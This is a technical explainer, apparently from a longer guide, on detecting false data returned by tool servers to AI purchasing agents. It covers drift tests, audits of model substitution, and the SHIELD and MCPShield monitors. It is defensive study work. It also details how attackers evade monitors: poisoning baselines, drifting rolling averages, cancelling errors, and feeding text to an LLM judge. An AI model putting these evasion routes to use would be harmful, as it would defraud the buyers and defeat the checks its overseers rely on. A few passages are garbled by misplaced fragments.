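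```text
χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected
   = 1.19 + 5.95 + 0.16 + 0.79                  = 8.09
```

The first two terms are for products out of stock and the last two for products in stock. With two categories, the 5% threshold is 3.84. The test statistic exceeds it, so the monitor raises an alarm.

Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether the applicants for credit still resemble those on whom they built a scoring model. With p as a category's share in the baseline and q as its share in the recent data, the formula is

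```text
PSI = sum of (q − p) × ln(q / p)
    = (0.80 − 0.90) × ln(0.80/0.90) + (0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20/0.10)
    = 0.012 + 0.069                              = 0.081
```

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value above 0.25 means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper limit at 0.2. By either rule, the stock levels have not changed substantially, although the chi-square test found a difference that chance would produce less than once in 200 tests.

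The disagreement arises because the rule of thumb uses the same cutoffs for every sample size. The review describes a result by Yurdakul and Naranjo that a rescaled PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution, so the right threshold depends on the number of responses and categories. For samples of 500 and 100, the 5% threshold is about 0.046 with two categories and 0.20 with ten. With ten categories, the PSI for an unchanged server would exceed 0.1 about half the time.

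The PSI is still useful for measuring the size of a shift, since a large enough sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant. It also works for prices if the monitor first sorts them into ranges. It has no finite value when a category is absent from one sample. If a supplier that has always quoted in euros returns a price in dollars, the monitor should report the new currency directly rather than wait for a statistical test.

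### Maximum mean discrepancy

Testing each field separately can miss a change in how the fields relate. Suppose half of a supplier's products are discounted and in stock, and the other half are at full price and out of stock. If the server swaps the stock status of the two halves, the shares of discounted and in-stock products both stay at 50%. Tests on either field alone would show no change, even though every discounted product now appears out of stock.

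Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole responses. It needs a kernel, which is a function k that scores how similar two responses are. With x and x′ as two baseline responses and y and y′ as two recent ones,

```text
MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)
```

The result is near zero when responses from different samples are as similar to each other as responses from the same sample are. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an estimator that does not compare any response with itself and allows samples of different sizes, such as 500 and 100 responses.

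In the stock example, one possible kernel is 1 if two responses agree on both discount and stock status, and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is then 0.5 within each sample and 0 between them, so MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0 = 1. If the kernel is instead the share of matching fields, all three averages are 0.5, and MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The choice of kernel therefore determines which changes the test can detect.

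The threshold usually comes from a permutation test. The monitor pools the two samples, then repeatedly splits the pool at random into groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD², typically a thousand times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD² at least as large as that of the original samples. This works for almost any measure of difference, but the responses must be interchangeable if nothing has changed. If the samples contain answers to several questions, the monitor should shuffle the answers to each question separately.

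Genuine responses also dilute the false ones in this test. If a share ε of the recent responses is false, MMD² is ε² times the value it would have if all of them were false. With one false response in twenty, MMD² is 1/400 of that value.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to check whether companies that offer a published language model have replaced or compressed it to save money. A customer collects outputs from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two samples come from the same distribution.

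The main experiments used 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages. The models continued each extract by up to 50 tokens, the units of text that a model produces. The kernel counted the positions where two continuations of the same extract had the same token, and gave zero for continuations of different extracts. With an average of ten continuations per extract in each of the two samples, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-generated.

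A kernel that recognised only identical continuations did worse, because small samples of long texts may contain no duplicates. But the kernel that also counts partial matches can give two different distributions an MMD of zero, and it was much less effective at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers inside the model.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 of them. An endpoint is the address at which a provider offers a particular model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints differed from the published model as much as a different model would. The test could not identify the cause of these differences, and a mistake in the provider's settings might have the same effect as a deliberate substitution.

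Later studies found conditions in which the test works poorly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* mixed outputs from a compressed model with genuine ones. When 20% came from the compressed model, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider. This is largely because MMD² scales with the square of the compressed model's share, so a 20% share leaves only 4% of the full MMD².

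Legitimate differences can also cause false alarms. For example, providers often add their own standing instructions, called a system prompt, to a customer's request. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentProv* that Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged the correct model in 67% of cases when such prompts were added. Their alternative records which of several equivalent tools the model chooses, such as one of three calendar programs, and ignores the wording of the output. It applies MMD to the frequencies of these choices in 20 situations, with 50 samples of each, and wrongly flagged the correct model in 7% of cases. In a separate test without added prompts, both methods detected all 630 substitutions.

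For a tool server, this suggests testing the data the customer cares about. Testing the price and stock fields instead of the text avoids an alarm when the supplier rewrites "in stock" as "available now".

Choosing sensitive questions can also reduce the cost. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, searched for inputs on which a model is almost evenly divided between two first words. On these inputs, a tiny change to the model can shift its choice, so a few samples are enough. In a benchmark of small modifications, their method scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best variant of Model Equality Testing scored 0.88 and cost $67. On 53 live endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes in 23 days, one of which was confirmed by a provider's public change log. A price database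 has no such evenly divided inputs, but the company can concentrate its samples on products for which a modest price change would alter its choice of supplier.

### Exact equality and MMD under noise

Chen and colleagues compared exact equality with MMD on tool responses. They again used each method to pick the genuine tool from among impostors with the same description, but this time they changed each value in both the recorded and the new responses with a fixed probability. The table shows how often each method found the genuine tool among four impostors.

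| Method | No noise | 10% of values altered | 20% of values altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equality | 95.2% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Response hashes | 95.2% | 75.2% | 65.7% |
| Structural distance | 95.2% | 95.0% | 92.7% |
| MMD | 95.2% | 95.6% | 94.9% |

Exact equality fails because one altered value makes the whole response count as different. If a response has ten values and each has a 20% chance of changing in any one answer, the recorded and new answers both stay intact only about 1% of the time. Nearly every answer then differs from its record, whether it comes from the genuine tool or an impostor. The structural distance averages over fields, so matching values still reduce it.

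In this experiment, MMD compared the two sets of responses by the four-character sequences they contained. Random changes make responses less alike both within each set and between the sets, so much of the noise cancels out. With eight impostors and 20% of the values altered, MMD succeeded in 94.4% of cases and the structural distance in 88.1%. With 10% altered, the difference between the two methods was too small to show which was better.

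These figures probably overstate how well all the methods work, because many impostors were again easy to recognise. With four impostors and 20% of values altered, comparing only the type and length of each response still succeeded in 90.5% of cases. The experiment also tested choosing among several tools, whereas raising an alarm about a single server requires a threshold.

The MMD in this experiment also did not account for which answer belonged to which question. If a server swaps the prices of VALVE-220 and VALVE-230, the set of responses contains almost the same text, so this form of MMD hardly changes. Gao and colleagues' kernel avoids the problem by comparing only answers to the same question. Exact equality still works better for deterministic tools, while MMD works better for search results, generated summaries and other answers that vary in several places at once.

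### CUSUM and small persistent shifts

A server that raises its prices by 1% may stay below the threshold of every weekly test. CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up small deviations over time until a persistent one becomes detectable. Suppose that each day the company calculates the average price ratio for the 40 products it buys. The average is normally 0.930, with a daily standard deviation of 0.010.

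```text
C(today) = max(0, C(yesterday) + x(today) − T − K)
alarm if C(today) > H

T = 0.930   the usual average
K = 0.005   half the shift the company wants to detect
H = 0.050   the alarm level
```

On an ordinary day the sum falls back towards zero, because x is usually below T + K. If the supplier's server raises its prices enough to move the average to 0.940, the sum grows by about 0.005 a day. The alarm comes after about ten days, provided the daily values are independent and roughly normally distributed. An alarm triggered only by a single day's value at least three standard deviations from the original average would take about 44 days. A second sum, with the signs reversed, detects falling prices.

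CUSUM suits the attack that Rostamzadeh and colleagues call continuous drift, in which the price rises a little with every call. But how quickly it detects a change depends on what the company averages. If only VALVE-220 is false, its ratio rises by 0.192, which moves the average over 40 products by 0.0048. CUSUM would then take about 40 days to raise an alarm, although the jump would be obvious in the record of that one product. The company could keep a separate sum for every product, but running that many tests would produce more false alarms.

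The independence assumption also fails for real prices, because today's price is usually the same as yesterday's. A genuine increase therefore looks like a persistent shift and will set off the alarm. Once someone has confirmed the new price with the supplier, the company can reset T.

A monitor that runs an ordinary 5% test every day on an unchanged server will raise a false alarm about every 20 days. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for language models that avoids this by accumulating evidence with e-values, a measure designed to remain valid under repeated checks. In each round, the monitor sends 800 short requests and compares the embeddings of the answers, prompt by prompt, using a distance closely related to MMD. In trials, it detected a replaced or compressed model in the next round. It took 18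 rounds, or about 18 hours, to detect a slight reduction in the randomness of the model's output.

A company can also monitor changes in what its agent does with the tool data, such as how often it completes an order. Bhardwaj (2026) calculates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a fall of ten percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs of each task. In experiments, a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is clear, reduced the number of runs by 78%. However, a company can learn little about false prices from either completion rates or success rates.

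### Honest reasons for a shift

A low p-value shows that the responses have probably changed, but not that anyone has tampered with them. In the survey of real servers by Chen and colleagues, the responses of three weather tools drifted because the weather changed. Leshin and colleagues found that one provider's endpoint triggered a change event in nearly every round. When asked about an alarm in December 2025, another provider confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

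For `get_price`, the company can allow for the most likely causes before it runs the test:

| Honest cause | Example | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Market move | Steel becomes 15% dearer | Divide by a competitor's price, or subtract the price that a steel index predicts |
| Season | Heating valves cost more in autumn | Compare with the same weeks of earlier years |
| Changed mix of requests | The agent starts buying larger valves | Compare each product with itself, or use a fixed list of products |
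| New format | The supplier quotes per pack of ten | Convert to the old unit once a reviewer has approved the change |

To predict the valve price from a steel index, the company fits a line such as price = a + b × index to past data. It then tests the differences between the actual and predicted prices. If steel rises in price and the valve price follows as usual, the differences stay small. The index has to come from a source that the supplier doesn't control.

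Every adjustment can also hide an attack. A company that divides by a competitor's price will not notice if someone raises both quotations together, and a seasonal baseline may mask a false increase in autumn. The company should therefore keep the unadjusted prices and also check them when the adjusted test raises an alarm.

Sometimes more than one baseline is legitimate. Gao and colleagues accepted both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of a model and flagged an endpoint only if it differed significantly from both. The purchasing company could do the same with a summer and a winter baseline. The rule does not increase the false alarm rate as long as one of the baselines is right, but it reduces the test's power.

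MCPShield, by Zhou and colleagues, uses a language model to judge a server's recent behaviour. It instructs the model not to treat change alone as malicious and reserves high scores for behaviour that conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. This should prevent many false alarms about routine updates, but it offers little protection against a false price from `get_price`, which doesn't conflict with the tool's description.

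### False data with the usual distribution

An attacker who knows which measurements a monitor tests can choose false data that leaves them unchanged. If the server adds ten euros to the price of one valve and takes ten euros off another, the average stays the same. If it exchanges the prices of two products, the whole distribution of prices stays the same, and no test on that distribution can detect the change, however many samples it uses. Comparing each product with its own history would reveal the exchange if the two prices were far apart, but it would miss false prices that stayed within each product's normal range.

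Such limits can still allow harm. If the supplier's genuine price has varied between 46 and 54 euros over the past year, a quotation of 53.00 does not stand out. That price still exceeds the competitor's 52.00, so the company makes the same 700-euro mistake as before.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains why the same problem affects tests of language models. Many different outputs are consistent with a model's distribution, so a dishonest provider can choose among them. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's supposedly random choices, removes most of this freedom. A trusted copy of the model with the same seed then produces the same token more than 98% of the time, so the customer can check individual outputs.

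A tool that runs random simulations, for example to estimate how often a valve will fail, could accept a seed in the same way. The customer could then rerun some of the simulations on a trusted copy and check that the results match almost exactly. A price quotation can't be reproduced from a seed, so to check one that looks normal, the company needs the supplier's real price from a source other than the tool server, such as a signed price list or a phone call to the sales office.

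## Monitors that learn what a server's responses normally look like

Statistical tests compare groups of responses, but an agent about to order valves has to accept or reject a single one. A monitor can help if it has already learned what the server's unmanipulated responses look like, such as which fields they contain and how much their numbers usually vary. SHIELD, by Rostamzadeh and colleagues, checks each response against earlier ones from the same session. MCPShield, by Zhou and colleagues, has a language model review a server's behaviour every few calls. Both work only if the server's responses were not manipulated while the monitor was learning.

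### How SHIELD decides whether to block a response

SHIELD sits between the agent and the tool server. It runs three tiers of checks, starting with the cheapest:

A monitor can check each response in three ways. Structural checks detect an empty result, a null in a field that usually has a value, or the absence of the requested item. Statistical checks detect numbers outside their learned range and unusual fields, record counts or timing. A language model assesses whether the response is plausible, given the task, the requested item and an earlier honest response.

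    as soon as a flag reaches the severity threshold:
        block the response and return an error to the agent
```

The structural checks take less than 0.1 milliseconds. They compare the response with a few facts from earlier calls and look for field names on a list of known warning signs. Rostamzadeh and colleagues wrote this list with their own nine attacks in mind, so it may work less well against others. The statistical checks, which account for most detections, don't use this list.

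For numbers, the statistical checks use the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the earlier values. Suppose the agent has already received prices of 44.00, 46.50, 48.50, 51.00 and 55.00 euros for five similar valves. The middle half runs from 46.50 to 51.00, so the interquartile range is 4.50. A common convention allows values up to 1.5 times this range beyond the middle half:

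```text
upper limit = 51.00 + 1.5 × 4.50 = 57.75
```

The monitor would then block the false price of 58.50. With a multiple of three, the limit would be 64.50 and the false price would pass. Rostamzadeh and colleagues chose SHIELD's multiple using tasks outside the benchmark, but do not state its value. The limit also depends on what the agent asked about earlier. If the earlier prices ranged from 20 to 100 euros, 58.50 would look ordinary.

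The language model rates the response as clean, suspicious or compromised, and SHIELD converts the rating to the same severity scale as the other flags. The main results use a medium threshold and only the flags from the structural and statistical checks, so they do not show whether the language model improves detection.

### What SHIELD achieved

With SHIELD, the mean attack success rate fell from 69.5% to 42.7%. The reduction varied widely between types of task:

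| Tasks | Without SHIELD | With SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Browser automation | 70.6% | 26.8% |
| Financial analysis | 73.8% | 28.9% |
| Navigation | 63.7% | 50.7% |
| Code repository management | 70.0% | 64.7% |

Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute the poor result for repositories to large responses with many fields. When many fields change legitimately, the baseline becomes noisy, and an attacker can remove or alter one of them without the change standing out. `get_price` has only six fields, so it is an easier case in this respect.

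SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest calls on average, ranging from 1.0% in the tasks for one attack to 15.5% in those for another. Since these calls came before the server turned dishonest, the difference probably reflects the tasks and tools rather than the attacks. At the average rate, an agent that makes ten honest calls has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent.

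The researchers report no results for servers that never returned manipulated responses, so their figures do not show how often SHIELD would interrupt ordinary work over several weeks. A lower attack success rate also does not mean that the agent obtained the correct data, because SHIELD replaces a blocked price with an error instead of the real price.

### Real data for the wrong item, and data that never arrives

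SHIELD worked best when the manipulation left a visible trace. It cut the success rate of semantic reversal, which includes giving a single false price, from 87.9% to 38.3% of sessions, and that of removing privacy flags from 90.8% to 43.1%. Removing the flags left a trace because a field that had always been present was now missing.

Entity spoofing, in which the server returns genuine data for the wrong item, still succeeded in 74.0% of sessions with SHIELD, compared with 90.6% without it. For example, an agent might ask for VALVE-220 and the server might look up VALVE-230, which costs 53.00 euros. A structural check should notice if the response names VALVE-230. But if the server changes the `sku` field to VALVE-220, SHIELD has nothing abnormal to detect, because the response has the right fields, the right item code and a realistic price.

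Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, describe the same problem in data analysis. In their example, a tool correctly reports the highest revenue as $450,000 but attributes it to the wrong store. A range check cannot catch this error because the amount is real. The agent needs evidence that connects the amount to the store, such as the original row in the table. In their tests the original tables remained intact, so the agent could correct its answer by rereading them, unless the attacker altered that response too. The purchasing agent has no such table unless the supplier also publishes its prices elsewhere.

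SHIELD could detect withheld data but could not restore it. When the server returned empty results, the attack success rate fell for only one of the six models, from 100% to 97.0%. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that detection still helps, because the agent stops with a clear error instead of repeating its request. The agent would need another server or some other trusted source to complete the task.

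They also report that SHIELD classified 75.6% of calls correctly in the entity-spoofing tasks, although the attack succeeded in 74.0% of those sessions. The accuracy figure probably includes the honest calls that SHIELD correctly let through, so it is a poor guide to how many false responses the monitor catches.

Attackers could also exploit SHIELD's exceptions for normal variation. For example, it accepts a single missing value in a financial record because legitimate records sometimes have gaps. These exceptions reduce false alarms, but an attacker who knows them could withhold one important value at a time.

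### MCPShield's periodic review

MCPShield's third stage, which comes after its mock calls and its checks on the machine, looks for servers that turn harmful later. For each call, it keeps a summary of the tool, its output (at most 800 characters by default) and its effects, including files read or written, processes started and network addresses contacted.

The first five calls form the baseline. After every three further calls, a language model compares recent behaviour with that baseline and scores the drift from 1 to 5. It also gives a reason and selects from eleven signals, such as `new_domain`, `file_write` and `output_shift`. Zhou and colleagues set the rejection threshold at 4.

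A false price could count as `output_shift`, but it should receive a low score, since the instructions do not treat change alone as malicious.

Zhou and colleagues tested the review on 16 attack patterns in which a server changed after approval. In their published example, a weather server switches to malicious tools at a random point between the fifth and fifteenth calls. With the settings above, reviews would follow calls 8, 11 and 14. A server that switched at call 9 could complete three harmful calls before the next review, and one that switched at call 5 would contaminate the baseline.

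The review caught from 1.4% of these attacks with GPT-4o mini to 26.7% with Gemini 3 Flash. These shares understate its ability because it received only the attacks that the two earlier stages had missed. Of the attacks that reached it, the review stopped about 14% with GPT-4o mini and about 88% with DeepSeek V3.2. The last two figures are rough because there were few attack patterns. The researchers turned the review off in their other five test suites.

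### SHIELD and MCPShield compared

| | SHIELD | MCPShield's periodic review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The content of each response | Outputs, tool definitions and actions on the machine |
| Timing | Before the agent reads the response | After every three calls |
| Decision | Fixed rules, with a language model as an extra tier | A language model |
| Cost | Milliseconds for the rules, plus one model call if the response reaches the last tier | On average, 29–78% as many tokens as the server's normal use |
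| Measured effect | Attack success fell from 69.5% to 42.7% | Caught 1.4–26.7% of attacks, after two other stages |
| False alarms | 7.7% of honest calls | No separate figure |

The measured effects are not comparable because Rostamzadeh and colleagues mostly tested false or missing data, while Zhou and colleagues tested servers meant to cause harmful actions. For the purchasing company, the evidence for SHIELD is more relevant because the attack consists of one wrong number. SHIELD's timing is also better because it can act before the agent places an order.

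MCPShield could be more useful than SHIELD for a local server that might steal files, since SHIELD checks only responses. MCPShield loses much of its evidence when the server is remote, because the customer cannot record which files the program opens or which processes it starts. Its verdict also depends heavily on the model it uses. Of the six models tested, GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected the fewest benign servers and Qwen3-235B the most.

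### Language models as judges of plausibility

A language model can use information that fixed rules ignore. For example, it might take into account that a stainless-steel valve usually costs more than a brass one, or that a delivery date falls before the order date. SHIELD's judge also receives an earlier honest response, so it can compare the new price of 58.50 with the earlier 48.50 instead of relying on general knowledge. However, the judge cannot tell from this comparison whether the supplier or an attacker raised the price.

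In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) found that models are less likely to question an unsupported fact when they can use it. In one arithmetic problem, the question added either that Jones was born in Ohio or that Jones sold each item for $3, neither of which the problem supported. A model given the birthplace replied that it had no financial information, but when given the invented price, it calculated a total of $42. Four open models called the question unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the invented fact allowed a calculation.

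The models had no instruction to reject facts introduced in the question, so accepting the price was reasonable. But a false quotation can seem just as reasonable to accept, because it gives the agent exactly the number it needs. A judge's instructions should therefore require it to check what evidence supports each value, as well as whether the response makes sense.

Madiraju also used the models as judges of worked solutions. The largest, with 26 billion parameters, rejected 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step, compared with 2.0% of intact ones. The smaller judges were no better at catching invented facts, and one called almost every solution valid. These were mathematics problems and fairly small models, so the percentages may not apply to a stronger model that checks tool responses.

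A judge can also fail by rejecting everything. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that flagged 99.0% of faulty agent runs and 100% of the correct ones. Its F1 score was still 0.852, but only because many of the test runs were faulty. Before using a judge, the purchasing company should test it on honest price quotations as well as false ones.

The judge reads text from the server it is judging, so an attacker can try to influence the verdict. Zhou and colleagues tested ten servers designed to influence the judge, and MCPShield stopped all of them with each of six models. But the server they describe in detail also accessed files and opened outside connections, which gave MCPShield other evidence. A server that only returned a false price would not leave that evidence.

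A safer use of a language model is to let it choose what to investigate. *FlowGuard* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that follows up suspicions with test calls and looks for evidence in what the server does. Its F1 score for unauthorised file access was 0.942. For a suspicious valve price, the equivalent would be to get the price from another source.

### Learning from examples of attacks

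A monitor can also learn from labelled attacks, so it does not need a separate baseline for each server. For an unrelated system also called *MCPShield*, Zavrak (2026) trained classifiers on honest and attacked agent sessions. One detected 81.8% of 77 sessions in which only the tool outputs were false. The classifier needed the text of the tool calls to perform well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.917 with the text and 0.640 with only tool names, response lengths and a code for the arguments.

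Such a classifier may not work with unfamiliar tools. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another. None ranked the attacks better than chance, although one of the designs had scored 0.996 when trained and tested on the second benchmark. The attacks used hidden instructions rather than false data, but a detector of false data could have the same problem. To train a classifier, the valve company would need examples from tools like its own, and it is unlikely to have any labelled false quotations. It could build a baseline for its own supplier using only honest quotations.

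### When the reference itself is false

Suppose the supplier's server returns 58.50 euros from the first call, when the correct price is 48.50. The monitor learns 58.50 as the normal price and raises no alarm. If someone later repairs the server, the monitor may flag the correct price as abnormal.

An attacker whose server responds honestly at first to pass a review also gives the monitor the responses it uses to recognise the later change. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe this as a paradox of timing. An attacker whose server returns false data from the start leaves the monitor no honest responses for comparison, but a review before approval then has a chance to find the false data.

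Every attack in the benchmark begins after a period of unmanipulated responses in the same session, which favours the monitor because SHIELD builds a new baseline for each session. If an attacker takes over the supplier's server on Monday night, a session on Tuesday morning starts with false prices, and SHIELD builds its baseline from them even though the server had returned correct prices for months. The company can avoid this by saving an approved baseline and checking the first calls of each new session against it.

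An attacker who falsifies even a few early responses can make the monitor accept much larger errors later. In the earlier example with five prices, replacing the highest with 90.00 euros would not change the upper limit, because the interquartile range ignores extreme values. If the server also replaced the second-highest price with 88.00 euros, the limit would rise from 57.75 to 150.25 euros.

Research on detectors in related fields usually assumes that the training data is clean. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026), which searches computer logs for intruders, assumes that its normal data comes from a trusted environment and excludes poisoned data from its threat model. *Skynet* (2026), which looks for anomalies in the work of AI agents, assumes that a representative collection of honest runs is available for training.

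A company that uses such a monitor must itself verify the assumption. For `get_price`, it could compare the first quotes with recent invoices or a price list that it received through another channel. It needs to do this only for the 40 products it buys.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

An attacker cannot gradually shift a fixed baseline, because it stays the same until someone replaces it. But it can go out of date, as the documentation recommender's recorded answers did in the survey by Chen and colleagues. If the supplier legitimately raises its prices by 6%, a monitor with a narrow fixed range will give false alarms until someone updates the range.

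A rolling baseline adapts by adding new responses and discarding old ones. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) gives the formula for a baseline that is the average of the last n values:

```text
c′ = c + (x − x_old) / n
```

Here c is the old average, x is the new value and x_old is the value that drops out. Suppose the monitor averages the last 20 prices of VALVE-220, which are all 48.50 euros, and accepts any price within 2.00 euros of the average. The monitor would block a sudden jump to 58.50. The attacker instead returns 50.50, the highest price the monitor accepts. This raises the average to 48.60, so the next false price can be 50.60.

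If the attacker always returns the highest accepted price, the thirteenth false response can be 52.09 euros, which is above the competitor's 52.00 and enough to make the purchasing agent switch supplier. By the forty-seventh false response, the monitor accepts 58.50. A fixed baseline with the same tolerance would have rejected anything above 50.50.

Keeping every past response makes the average harder to move, because each new response has less weight. If the monitor starts with the same 20 prices and discards none, the attacker needs about 1,100 false responses before it accepts 58.50. But the monitor is then slow to adapt to a real price increase. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) notes that anomaly detectors often need regular retraining because their environment changes, and it analyses how an attacker can exploit the retraining when the detector keeps only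 a limited number of data points.

SHIELD reduced the success rate of continuous drift from 77.1% to 40.5%, but Rostamzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a patient attacker could keep every step below the threshold. They did not measure how the speed or starting time of the drift affects its success. Their sessions allowed at most 15 tool calls, which left little time for very slow drift.

The company can combine the two kinds of baseline. A rolling average detects sudden jumps, while a fixed reference limits the total change. If the company last confirmed a price of 48.50 euros, it could require a new confirmation whenever the rolling average moves more than 3% from that figure. In the example above, this rule would raise an alarm after the twelfth false response, just before the price passed 52.00. Once the supplier has confirmed a new price through another channel, that price becomes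 the fixed reference.

This combination can still miss changes that cancel out. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) examined monitors that compare a simulated agent's observations with a learned model's predictions. The monitors did not detect added errors that swung evenly above and below zero. A dishonest supplier's server could likewise quote 50.40 euros when the agent is about to order and 46.60 at other times. The average would remain 48.50, and both prices would stay within the 2.00-euro tolerance. If a competitor charged 49.50, the agent would buy there and pay one euro too much for each valve.

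## Handling alarms, false alarms and rejected data

An alarm about the price of VALVE-220 may mean that someone has tampered with the supplier's server, or only that steel has become more expensive. The company has to decide what the agent does until the cause is known, where to get the correct price, and whether earlier orders relied on a false one. These decisions are difficult because manipulated responses are probably rare, so most alarms will be false even if the monitor is fairly accurate.

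### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the purchasing agent makes 1,000 calls and receives one manipulated response. The monitor has SHIELD's false positive rate of 7.7% and is assumed to detect 60% of manipulated responses.

```text
false alarms = 999 × 0.077 = 76.9
true alarms  =   1 × 0.60  =  0.6

share of alarms that are real = 0.6 / (0.6 + 76.9) = 0.8%
```

At 60% detection, only about one alarm in 129 (0.8%) is real. Catching every manipulated response would raise that share to only 1.3%, because honest calls would still produce 77 false alarms for each real one. For half of the alarms to be real at 60% detection, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.06%.

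An alarm is still evidence, since it raises the probability of manipulation from 0.1% to 0.8%. But nobody knows how common manipulated responses are. If only one response in 10,000 is manipulated, about one alarm in 1,300 is real.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described this problem for computer networks in 2000. The base rate is the share of all events that are attacks, and the fallacy is to ignore it when judging an alarm. The calculation above is an instance of Bayes' theorem:

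```text
                              P(attack) × P(alarm | attack)
P(attack | alarm) = ---------------------------------------------------
                    P(attack) × P(alarm | attack)
                              + P(no attack) × P(alarm | no attack)
```

Axelsson's example was a small network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, the share drops to about 2%.

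People stop responding to alarms that are often false. Axelsson cited research on operators of power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would lose faith in a system long before half of its alarms were false, though no one had tested this in computer security. Burglars have long exploited the same weakness by breaking in during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. An attacker who controls a tool server could send odd but harmless values for a few weeks, until the company widens the range it accepts or stops investigating the alarms.

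### Reducing the number of false alarms

Frequent testing produces more false alarms. If the company monitors 50 tools and tests each one daily at the usual 5% significance level, it will average 2.5 false alarms a day and have at least one on 92% of days.

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per test, the 50 tools together produce a false alarm about every 20 days. However, the test would also miss more of the smaller shifts. In the earlier Kolmogorov–Smirnov example with 500 and 100 prices, the threshold would rise from 0.149 to 0.214. Nobody has measured this trade-off for SHIELD, because Rostamzadeh and colleagues leave stricter and looser settings to future work.

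The company can also require two monitors to agree before raising an alarm. If each had the error rates above and they erred independently, together they would raise about six false alarms in 1,000 calls instead of 77, but they would detect only 36% of manipulated responses. About 6% of the joint alarms would be real. In practice, false alarms would fall by less, because a genuine price increase would set off both monitors.

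A better second check uses different evidence. Suppose the agent responds to each alarm by querying another source for the same price, and that source contradicts 95% of the false prices and 1% of the honest ones. Fewer than one of the 77 false alarms would remain, and about 43% of the confirmed alarms would be real. The agent makes the extra query only after an alarm, so the check adds little overhead.

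Grouping alarms by server saves reviewers work. A single library update can change the output of several tools at once, and a reviewer should receive the resulting alarms as one case with one probable cause. The number of alarms in a group also helps distinguish real changes from chance. At a false positive rate of 7.7%, 20 honest calls to one server would produce six or more alarms only about 0.3% of the time if false alarms were independent, while a server that manipulated all 20 responses would produce about 12. But honest updates also cause clusters, so a cluster shows that something on the server has changed, not who changed it.

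*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses how to respond to a detector's signals. Acting on every signal is expensive, and ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes policies based on waiting times. The purchasing company could likewise hold an order for an hour while it collects more evidence, provided the valves aren't urgent.

### Matching the response to the evidence and the harm

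The company has five main responses to an alarm, and each has a weakness.

| Response | Effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The agent uses the value, and a reviewer can examine it later | Does not stop a bad order |
| Warn the agent | The model reads the value with a note of the doubt | Models often use doubtful values anyway |
| Ask a person | The order waits for a decision | Slow, and people tire of false alarms |
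| Block the response | The agent receives an error instead of the value | The agent may decide badly without it |
| Suspend the server | No agent can call any of its tools | Stops honest work as well |

Software for most of these already exists. In Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate at eight points in an agent's work. One of these points comes after a tool returns its output and before the model reads it. Each check is independent, so the host application has to supply any history, such as earlier alarms about the same server.

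Microsoft's draft gateway specification offers three policies for a flagged response: block it, log it, or "sanitize" it by removing the dangerous part. Sanitizing works for a hidden instruction or a leaked password, but it can't repair a false price because the gateway has no correct price to replace it with. The draft also includes an automatic cut-off, which rejects calls to a tool after a set number of consecutive failures (five by default). A server that returns false prices never triggers the cut-off, because its calls succeed.

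The right response to an alarm depends on what the agent will do with the value. For the order of 200 valves, the company could lose 700 euros, and a single alarm has a 0.8% chance of being real, so the expected loss is about 5.40 euros. That justifies a two-minute phone call to the supplier but not half an hour of a buyer's time. For 2,000 valves, the expected loss is 54 euros. If the agent is only writing a summary of market prices, a note beside the figure is enough.

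| Evidence | Summary of market prices | Order for 200 valves |
|---|---|---|
| One flag from a range check | Log it and mark the price as unconfirmed | Hold the order and query a second source |
| A second source contradicts the price | Leave the price out | Block the price and ask a buyer |
| The supplier confirms that the price was false | Suspend the server and correct the summary | Suspend the server and trace earlier orders |

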